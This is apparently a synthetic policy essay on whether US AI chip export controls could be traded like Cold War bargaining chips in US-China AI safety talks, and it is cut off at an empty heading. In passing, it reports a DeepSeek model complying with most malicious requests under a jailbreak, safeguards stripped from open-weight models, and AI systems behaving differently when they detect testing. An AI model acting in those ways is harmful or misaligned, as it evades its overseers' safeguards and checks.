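# Why AI chip export controls differ from Cold War bargaining chips

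## Bargaining chips in arms control and US controls on AI chips

In arms control, a bargaining chip is a weapon program that a government builds or keeps partly to trade it away. The term became common in Washington around 1970, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. When the Nixon administration asked Congress to pay for new weapons, it argued in part that American negotiators would need something to give up.

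Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips, the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models, and of the machines used to make them. People who want the two countries to cooperate on the dangers of advanced AI often describe these export controls in the language of SALT, as something the United States could partly relax in return for specified conduct by China. But an export control is a rule against selling a product that private companies own, and much of the supply chain runs through allied countries. Whether such a rule can serve as a bargaining chip the way a missile program did depends on what made missile programs tradable.

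### How a weapon becomes a bargaining chip

The usual examples of bargaining chips come from two treaties. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States accepted a tight limit on Safeguard, its planned missile defense, and the Soviet Union accepted the same limit on its own system. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States gave up the Pershing II and cruise missiles it had begun stationing in Western Europe in 1983, and the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s.

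The political scientists Robert Bresler and Robert Gray examined the tactic while SALT was still under way, in "The Bargaining Chip and SALT" (1977). In its pure form it needs four conditions:

- One side pays for the capability. Money spent on radars and missiles shows the rival that the program is real. It also gives the owner a reason of its own to stop, since a deal saves the rest of the bill.
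- The other side fears it. Bargaining value is what the rival would give up to have the program stopped, and an expensive weapon that worries nobody has none.
- The owner can stop it by its own decision. A government that is the only customer for a missile can cancel the order, whatever the contractor thinks.
- Both sides can see that it has stopped. Satellites could photograph missile defense sites, and the INF Treaty added inspectors on the ground.

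Real cases fit this only roughly. The INF missiles were based in allied countries, so Washington needed the support of its hosts. Safeguard had so many opponents in the Senate that Moscow could reasonably wonder whether Congress would cancel it without any Soviet concession. A usable bargaining chip is a program that the government would keep without a deal but give up for one, and the rival has to believe this. A rival can wait if the government obviously means to cancel the program anyway, and no deal is possible if the government values the program too highly to give it up.

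### AI chips and compute

An AI model consists of very large tables of numbers, and training or running it mostly involves multiplying these tables together. An AI chip, typically a graphics processing unit like those the US company Nvidia designs, performs many thousands of the required multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. It needs very fast memory next to the processor to keep its arithmetic units busy, and fast links to other chips so that thousands of them can work on one model together.

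Compute is the total processing capacity available for this work. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of its parameters (the numbers in the tables) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's A100, one of the main AI chips in use when the controls began, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision usual for training, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that lower rate, training the model would take about 1,500 years on one A100 or about eight weeks on 10,000 of them.

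The same arithmetic explains why a government might want to deny a rival AI chips and why the denial is never total. A developer whose chips are a third as fast can use three times as many, wait three times as long, or look for a training method that needs fewer operations. All of these take more money or time, but the developer can still build the model. Running a finished model for millions of users requires the same chips, so a country short of compute also has to choose between serving customers and training the next system. Compute is also easier to move than hardware, because a company in Shenzhen can rent a data center in Malaysia without taking delivery of a chip.

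### What the controls forbid

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, began to require a license for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse applications. The rule covered chips that reached two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers processed. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's links to other chips. The A100 slightly exceeded the first threshold (312 × 16 = 4,992) and exactly met the second.

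The same rule covered chipmaking equipment for Chinese factories that produce advanced semiconductors, and it barred Americans from helping such factories without a license. Nvidia's most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so the Bureau also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The United States acted alone at first, although during the Cold War it had restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc with its allies through a committee known as CoCom.

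The main changes since then:

- October 2023: The Bureau dropped the link-speed test, because Nvidia had designed a version of the A100 with slower links for Chinese customers, and added a test of performance relative to the chip's area.
- December 2024: The Bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and to more kinds of chipmaking equipment.
- January to May 2025: The outgoing Biden administration published limits on AI chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned them before the main provisions took effect.
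- April to August 2025: The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had developed specifically to comply with US rules, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), and then let the sales resume.
- January 2026: The Commerce Department opened the much stronger H200 to case-by-case licensing.
- November 16, 2026: The Commerce Department moved against Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in data centers abroad. Exporters now need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

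The November rule closes a wide gap, if the government enforces it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centers overseas would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that the H200 remains the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can buy directly under license (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The rest of the October 2022 controls are largely intact. Members of Congress are trying to add tighter chip controls, a location-tracking requirement for exported chips and limits on cloud access to this month's defense authorization bill, Lianhe Zaobao reported in early December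 (*美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*).

The United States has both tightened and loosened the controls, and it has loosened them in exchange for benefits unrelated to AI risk. According to US officials, these were access to Chinese rare earths in 2025 and, in the case of the H200, a share of Nvidia's revenue.

### US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to former Biden administration officials, whose account The Korea Times repeats, the Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to unwinding the chip controls. This is the closest the public record comes to an attempt to treat the controls as a bargaining chip, but it rests only on the American side's recollection. The Biden administration did not agree to the trade and left office without a second round of talks.

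Biden and Xi reached one understanding on AI, agreeing in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credits years of "Track Two" talks, the unofficial meetings of experts that governments sometimes use to float ideas. Washington made no concession on chips in return, and it tightened the controls again a few weeks later. Neither government had announced any wish to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and neither could check the other's compliance, so the understanding is weak evidence about how to secure a commitment that required either side to give something up.

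Donald Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, the two governments set up a Board of Trade. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the May and September summits together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to January 10, 2027. The visible steps on AI came in September.

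In the weeks before the Washington summit, Beijing was accusing the United States of running a "Cold War playbook" against Chinese AI. KPBS also reports that the two governments worry about different things. The United States worries about cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control over AI systems, while China worries about regime stability and self-reliance in hardware. This difference is one reason a trade looks natural in theory, since each side could supply something that addresses the other's concerns.

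On September 20 Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Bessent proposed a system through which the two governments would alert each other to AI incidents, but chip controls stayed out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). AI risk was now being handled by the officials who negotiate tariffs and rare earths and who had bargained over export controls the year before, so the two governments would not have needed a new channel to link chips to AI safety.

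The summit later that week produced a standing dialogue and an agreement to set up an incident channel. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both official texts, which also differ slightly on when the next exchange would take place, "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

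Export controls were not part of these talks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC that the United States had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues", and that nobody had raised them in the New York talks on AI. China's Foreign Ministry announced eight results of the summit and did not mention the controls. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, called the silence "especially strange" because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden, according to The Korea Times. In SALT, by contrast, the US and Soviet delegations discussed missile defense from the first rounds. Beijing stated its terms on the chip controls in 2024, but Washington has made no public offer to lift them in return for conduct on AI risk.

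Chan's explanation is that Beijing has grown more confident in its own chip industry and can live with the existing controls. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, puts more weight on domestic politics: powerful groups in Washington want tighter controls, their counterparts in Beijing want self-reliance, and neither government can risk being seen conceding anything. If Chan is right, the controls are losing bargaining value. Triolo's account implies that Beijing may still place a high value on having them lifted, but that the leaders would have to trade them quietly or call the trade something else.

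The events of November offer some evidence on this but do not settle it. The Commerce Department announced its rule on overseas data centers three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, which The Straits Times took to mean the trade truce. This reaction suggests that Beijing still cares about compute. But Chan was talking about controls already in place, and a sharp reaction to a new one is compatible with his view. Beijing also showed restraint on November 24, when it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that the United States needs for chips and military equipment.

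The November rule also does not appear to have been designed as a bargaining chip. It followed the Republican defeat in the midterm elections and a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese agent. Both gave more influence to officials who wanted tighter limits. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with China, so he was probably the official best placed to offer one in exchange for the other.

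After the Shenzhen meeting of November 19, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, and said that this had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. The understanding resembles the one on nuclear weapons, including its weaknesses. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how compliance would be monitored. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. HeadTopics reports that neither that account nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned AI chips, though the presidents may have discussed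 them in private. Xi did say that the two sides should constructively manage the disagreements they cannot resolve at once, which NDTV interprets as a veiled reference to the new measures.

Both governments had sketched an agenda for the exchange they had promised for November, and neither agenda included chips. In a November 10 speech covered in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed a shared definition of "major risk", rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a wider international setting for the talks.

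It is unclear whether the meeting took place. The governments had announced no separate date by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). UDN, a Taiwanese news site, then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed November 27. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, however, described the exchange only as due that month. On December 3, Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at China's embassy in Washington, reviewed the year in US–China relations. Lianhe Zaobao's report of his remarks did not mention an AI meeting the week before. He looked ahead to a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

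## Three views on bargaining with the controls

On May 6, a week before the Beijing summit, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering talks on AI. Specialists in Washington began to argue about what such talks would mean for the chip controls. Domino Theory, a news site, described two camps. One believed that safety talks required tighter controls, and the other believed they required looser ones. Over the summer, several researchers argued for leaving the controls out of the talks.

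Proponents of all three views want some kind of dialogue with China and accept that both countries would gain from keeping certain AI capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. They disagree about what would make Beijing act on that interest and whether access to AI chips has any part in it.

### Tighten first, bargain later

Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration. Under Biden, he led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council, where he helped put the chip controls in place. He now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and argues for tightening the controls.

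In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit, McGuire puts China eight months behind the United States in AI. He thinks closing this gap is Chinese leaders' main concern, ahead of terrorists with AI models, and that they believe they can do it. He argues that they would therefore probably refuse any agreement that slowed Chinese development. If they did sign one, he thinks they would be unlikely to comply, and Washington could not check whether they had.

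History adds to his pessimism. Leading Chinese military strategists, he writes, treat arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. On his account American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, and within nine months of it their governments had signed the hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. (This overstates the contrast a little. Both countries had already signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent.)

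McGuire sees only a few ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen the controls and hope for good faith, or wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to do what the missile crisis did. He prefers what he calls "maximum pressure", which means closing every loophole in the controls until the American lead reaches 18 or 24 months. Faced with a lead that large and still growing, Chinese leaders would come to see American AI as a threat to their security and would welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on it. They would also be more likely to keep their word, because they would expect superior American models to help detect and punish cheating.

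McGuire attaches so much weight to the extra months because he expects capability gaps to grow quickly. He writes that AI models, which he describes as hacking weapons, double in capability every four months, by whatever measure he is using. At that pace, the leader's models would be four times as capable as the follower's with an eight-month lead, about 23 times as capable with an 18-month lead, and 64 times as capable with a 24-month lead.

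Under McGuire's plan, the United States would never bargain away the controls. He wants Washington to tell Beijing from the start that the dialogue will not cover them, and he compares selling AI chips to China with helping the Soviet nuclear weapons program. The United States would eventually limit its own AI instead. This makes the American lead the bargaining chip, roughly as Safeguard was in SALT, and the controls are meant to make Beijing fear that lead.

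For the controls to work as a bargaining chip, Beijing would have to believe that Washington might give up its lead. McGuire told Mallaby (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, that the United States should make it enduring policy to keep as large a lead over China as possible. A Chinese official who heard that would have reason to doubt that the lead was ever negotiable. The modest limits McGuire has in mind might still let Washington keep most of its lead, but he does not say what they are.

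McGuire also does not show how he arrives at 18 to 24 months. He argues that the compute needed for a leading model keeps growing, while Chinese firms still depend on American technology that they buy legally, rent through the cloud, smuggle in, or use to make their own chips. The controls should therefore hurt more each year if the loopholes are closed. Recent test results suggest the opposite. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the top Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. However, a percentage on a benchmark does not convert into months, and scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. McGuire could also reply that the loopholes stayed open throughout. The November rule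 on overseas data centers closes one of the largest, so the coming year will test his forecast better than the past one did.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on May 14 during the Beijing summit, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening the controls and stopping Chinese labs from distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' outputs). On safety, it argues that labs in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

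Anthropic adds that Chinese labs already take fewer precautions. As of last year, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. US government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but expects them to go best while the United States has a large advantage.

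The company has other reasons to want tighter controls. Chinese labs compete with it for customers, often with models that are free to download, and for scarce hardware. As McGuire said in the debate with Mallaby, every American AI company was short of compute, so an American lab might buy each AI chip that Nvidia does not sell in China.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked the memo in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer. His evidence is thin, because the mathematical model he cites is about the number of teams in a race, not the distance between them. He is more persuasive when he argues that tighter controls will undermine cooperation with China, especially if governments come to rely on verification devices built into AI chips. Presumably he means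 that such devices are of little use in a country that runs only its own hardware. Ding allows that the controls might be worth the loss of cooperation, but he wants their supporters to acknowledge it.

Ding also questions the urgency. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, which would make a lead of a year or two very valuable. Based on the history of electricity and other general-purpose technologies, Ding thinks AI will probably take a decade or more to change the balance of power. In that case, a short lead would matter much less, and the incentive the controls give China to build its own chip industry would matter more. He adds that many of the people best placed to criticize the memo, including former Biden officials who shaped AI policy, now work for Anthropic or hope to.

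Treasury Secretary Bessent partly supports this view and has described a simple version of McGuire's mechanism. Domino Theory reports that he told CNBC on May 14 that the talks would be different if China had such a large lead over the United States. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that he also attributed China's interest in guardrails to the American lead.

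But a lead could also matter by influencing Washington. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence that the US is ahead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. If this is the main effect, the lead helps to secure an American signature, but we can infer little from it about what Beijing would sign. Bessent did not say in May how much of the lead he attributed to the controls, and the administration had approved limited sales of the H200 in January. By November, when his department directed the rule on overseas data centers, he was acting much as McGuire would have advised.

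Technology policy analyst Paul Triolo objects that Anthropic never explains how deeper talks on safety would survive the diplomatic damage from tighter controls. In a reply that Domino Theory quotes, he wrote that a public strategy that attributes Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Part of his objection is about tone, and a government could tighten the controls without making those accusations publicly.

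Triolo made a more serious argument the year before in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack the data centers that could produce it instead of negotiating, and China might move against Taiwan, where factories make the most advanced AI chips. McGuire's plan depends on this fear bringing Beijing to the table, but it could lead Beijing to take one of these steps instead.

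Cold War history offers some support for each of the three views. When the first Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks and stayed away for more than a year. Moscow signed the INF Treaty four years after the walkout. The pressure from the deployment first broke off the talks and may later have helped produce the treaty, but relations in between were among the most dangerous of the Cold War.

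So far the chip controls have not provoked a break of that kind. Even after the November rule, the two presidents pledged in Shenzhen to cooperate more closely on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. This counts against the simplest version of Triolo's warning. But it offers little support for McGuire's view, since a general pledge requires no concessions and Beijing has given no sign of accepting limits on its models.

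Triolo proposes opening a bilateral channel on advanced AI and relaxing some controls as a confidence-building measure, perhaps beginning with hardware for running finished models. He does not specify a concession in return. He counts lost sales by Nvidia and chipmaking equipment companies among the main costs of the controls, and he works for a consultancy that advises businesses.

### Trade the controls for a safety agreement

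Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote a long essay supporting the controls in January 2023. He changed his mind this year, partly because of a book tour in China for his biography of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He told The Wire China that friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect little interest in AI safety in China. But people kept raising the subject before he did, over eight days and about 30 conversations.

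Mallaby's evidence is suggestive but limited. His Chinese publisher organized the trip, and the people he met were mostly AI researchers and technology executives who had reason to be polite to a visiting author. Mallaby reports that his translator warned him not to read too much into it, because the Communist Party had little interest in anything except acceleration. He presents his conclusion as a reason to try for a deal and says he is not at all certain of getting one.

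Mallaby's case for trading the controls begins with their results and depends little on the trip. DeepSeek produced an impressive model more than two years after the controls began, other Chinese companies followed, and in May Mallaby estimated that they were six months behind. In his debate with McGuire, he added that a few months hardly matter when companies and armies need longer than that to put a new model to use. McGuire conceded that the controls leaked. He said DeepSeek could have trained its next model entirely on rented American cloud services without anyone breaking the law.

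Mallaby also sees a drawback to the controls. In 2022 American officials faced two dangers from AI, that China would use it against them and that it would spread to terrorists, criminals and rogue states. He thinks they had to choose between addressing one or the other, because a government that treats China as the enemy and cuts off its chips cannot also recruit it to police everyone else. He calls the controls an "act of aggression", mainly meaning that anyone on the receiving end would see them that way.

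The second danger worries Mallaby more now because of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot cut off their access. Anthropic and OpenAI could do so when hackers used Claude and ChatGPT in an attack on Mexican systems. In April Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and it withheld the model from general release. Mallaby fears that someone will publish an open-weight model with the same abilities, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

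Mallaby's remedy borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which let other countries have civilian nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. The US and Chinese governments would review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow the most dangerous ones to be released with open weights. Other countries would have to go along, since none has a complete AI industry. To get Beijing's agreement, Washington might offer to loosen or remove the chip controls, an offer Mallaby calls a "sweetener". He would not remove them unilaterally, and he accepts that they may have to stay while the talks begin.

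McGuire's warning about loosening the controls and hoping for the best doesn't apply to this proposal, because Washington could withhold the chips until China had met the conditions of the trade. Washington can also check at least one of Mallaby's conditions, since anyone can see whether a company has posted its model for download. Checking that a government reviewed a model thoroughly before release would be far harder.

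A better objection came from Eliot Chen, who interviewed Mallaby for The Wire China. A Chinese chief executive had told Mallaby he was unsure how long his company could keep its models open-weight. Chen asked why the United States should negotiate if China is going to restrict the models for its own reasons. Anthropic also observes that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. In that case Washington would be trading chips for something it was about to get anyway. Moscow had the same problem with Safeguard when the Senate looked ready to cancel it. Mallaby's answer is that Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home and still let companies release open-weight versions abroad, where they would mostly trouble Western networks. That is plausible, but it means that Washington would get less for the chips than a change in Chinese policy as a whole.

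The deal would also bind the United States, which places no restrictions on open-weight models and encourages them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. McGuire, who shares Mallaby's concern about such models, pointed out in the debate that restricting them would raise constitutional free speech questions and face opposition from a strong lobby. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who also debated the idea with Mallaby, thinks the deal would be hard to draft because, while a nuclear weapon can be defined in a treaty, the same AI model can help a security engineer or a criminal.

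McGuire's main reply to Mallaby is that no opportunity was lost. He said Biden officials considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea because they thought it would be much riskier than a clear American advantage, which they believed they could achieve. They also expected Beijing to treat any agreement as the kind of trap that it believed had helped defeat the Soviet Union. The United States would have ended up giving away its technology.

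This explains the decision, but the officials never made the offer, so their prediction that China would refuse it was not tested. By the American account, when Chinese diplomats did tie AI safety to the controls in Geneva, Washington declined.

McGuire makes a stronger case when he says that the two sides need no chips to cooperate where their interests coincide. He cites the quiet cooperation between Americans and Russians during the Cold War on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The NPT also supports his claim, though he does not use it this way. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it while CoCom's embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc was in full force, and Moscow did not make lifting the embargo a condition. It did insist that Washington drop a plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, because it feared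 the plan would give West Germany a share in their control. The shared interest was therefore not quite enough, but the concession that completed the deal was about the spread of nuclear weapons, the subject of the treaty. As McGuire noted, China did not join the treaty until 1992.

He also used the worry about open-weight models as an argument for the controls. The best ones came from China, he argued, so restricting Chinese compute was the quickest way to hold them back. Yet he admitted that improved methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and that a small model on a personal computer might one day do the things both men fear. He said he had no good answer to this. That concedes a lot to Mallaby, because export controls on AI chips cannot stop a model that hardly needs those chips.

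### What Chinese officials and scholars ask for

Trading away the controls requires China to offer something in return, and Chinese officials do not talk about making such a trade. On November 17, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new rule on overseas data centers economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry's statement the same day, in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), threatened countermeasures but also called for resolving differences through consultation. Neither ministry mentioned AI safety. When Xi spoke about AI in Washington in September, he called for joint efforts to prevent its misuse and, in China Daily's account, did not bring up chips.

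Describing the controls as illegitimate affects any bargain over them, because lifting illegitimate controls would only restore normal trade, and China would owe nothing in return. Washington would see the same step as a major concession and expect one from China. In SALT, neither side claimed a right to have the other's missile defenses removed, so the negotiators started with more similar ideas of what was normal.

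Research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai come closest to stating a link, though their article is not an official offer. Their account of the May summit calls chips the most consequential and easily verified test of "both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. They expect phased consultations on specific issues and see little prospect of a single comprehensive relaxation. They describe a sign of good faith that Washington would give to help the talks along, whereas Mallaby has in mind a concession in exchange for restrictions on models.

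The Fudan researchers also explain why a conditional offer might fail. Just as the summit began, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. When the researchers wrote in late May, Nvidia had not delivered any. The US government would take part of the sales revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which made the Chinese side worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. Trump said that China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own chips. The researchers blame American conditions as well, and write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. A chips-for-cooperation offer would add more conditions to a product that Beijing was already reluctant to accept.

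It is hard to tell from public statements how much Beijing would give for unconditional access. Scholars quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* say that American restrictions will not stop the steady development of Chinese AI, but buyers who want a lower price also play down their need. Anthropic points out that it is mainly Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile, while executives of Chinese AI companies complain of shortages. One executive described the effect of supplying restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". Anthropic quotes these executives to support its own case, but they have little obvious reason to exaggerate their weakness.

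The stock market's reaction the day after the November rule provides some less partisan evidence. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), shares in the Chinese AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent, while those of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 percent. Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI in the near term and speed up China's switch to domestic chips. Dexter Roberts, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the paper that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan.

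Beijing may already be giving Washington something in return for restraint. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding behind the trade truce, under which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing, though each side has complaints about how the other has kept it. As long as the understanding survives, Chinese negotiators can ask why they should promise anything on AI to get restraint they already have. They may also care more about preventing new controls than about removing old ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate day and night with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

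### Keep the controls out of the talks

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, July 2026) that the United States should not even contemplate giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models. They want government specialists from both countries to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing AI models and making them safer. Their initial list of risks covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could bring down critical infrastructure.

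Like MacCarthy and Schonander, who cite him on the point, McGuire wants to keep the controls off the agenda. But he hopes the talks will eventually produce agreements that constrain Chinese AI, which they consider a mistake. The controls are meant to limit the capabilities of Chinese models, and MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the safety talks must not become another way of doing this. Pressure on China to abandon open-source models would look like an attempt to limit its capabilities, particularly from a government that promotes its own open-source models. Red lines and limits on release might come later, after the two sides have built some confidence in each other.

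Their model is the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. Each government adopted the policy for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it. This description is fair, but it also means the approach cannot secure restraint that one side would find costly, such as withholding a commercially valuable AI model.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the most developed argument against bargaining. His program relies partly on fieldwork in China, so he has something to gain from open channels. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and researchers would meet to share warnings about new threats and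 ways of testing for them.

The first concerns the quality of the safety work Washington would get from a deal. Nobody yet knows how to keep advanced AI systems safe as they become more capable. Progress depends on people who want to solve the problem and keep working at it, and a government that takes up safety as a concession to another country will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials are interested only in chips, he writes, the Americans should walk away.

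Sheehan also thinks better information would make the race less dangerous. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume it has none and feel pressure to drop their own. In his experience, talks would soon reveal whether Chinese officials had thought seriously about a risk, because someone who has built a test for it can answer detailed questions. Talks would not prove that the officials were telling the truth.

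He acknowledges that some exchanges would be delicate, since knowing how to test a model for a dangerous ability can come close to knowing how to build it in. His rule of thumb is to favor techniques that improve safety far more than capability, so one that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. China Daily reports that at a Brookings event in October, he suggested starting with the risk of losing control of AI systems and the problem of systems that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

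Sheehan's objection to half-hearted safety work is convincing for research and testing, whose value depends mostly on effort that outsiders can hardly measure. It is weaker for simple acts. A company that withholds a model's weights keeps the model from criminals even if it resents the rule, just as a missile scrapped for bad reasons is still gone. Mallaby's trade depends partly on such acts, so Sheehan's argument rules out less than he suggests. Sheehan also treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that parallel action may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

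Other specialists doubt that a bargain is possible, whatever its merits. Chan told The Straits Times in November that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for now. The two governments see the risks differently, and they lack the data needed for such negotiations.

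Keeping the subjects apart may be difficult. In Geneva the United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly diplomats and political officials, and the discussion drifted to trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with specialists. But Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the September discussion of AI took place inside the economic and trade consultations, alongside tariffs and the extension of the truce. Chinese officials can bring up the controls in that setting, and the November rule has given them a reason to.

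### The facts they disagree on

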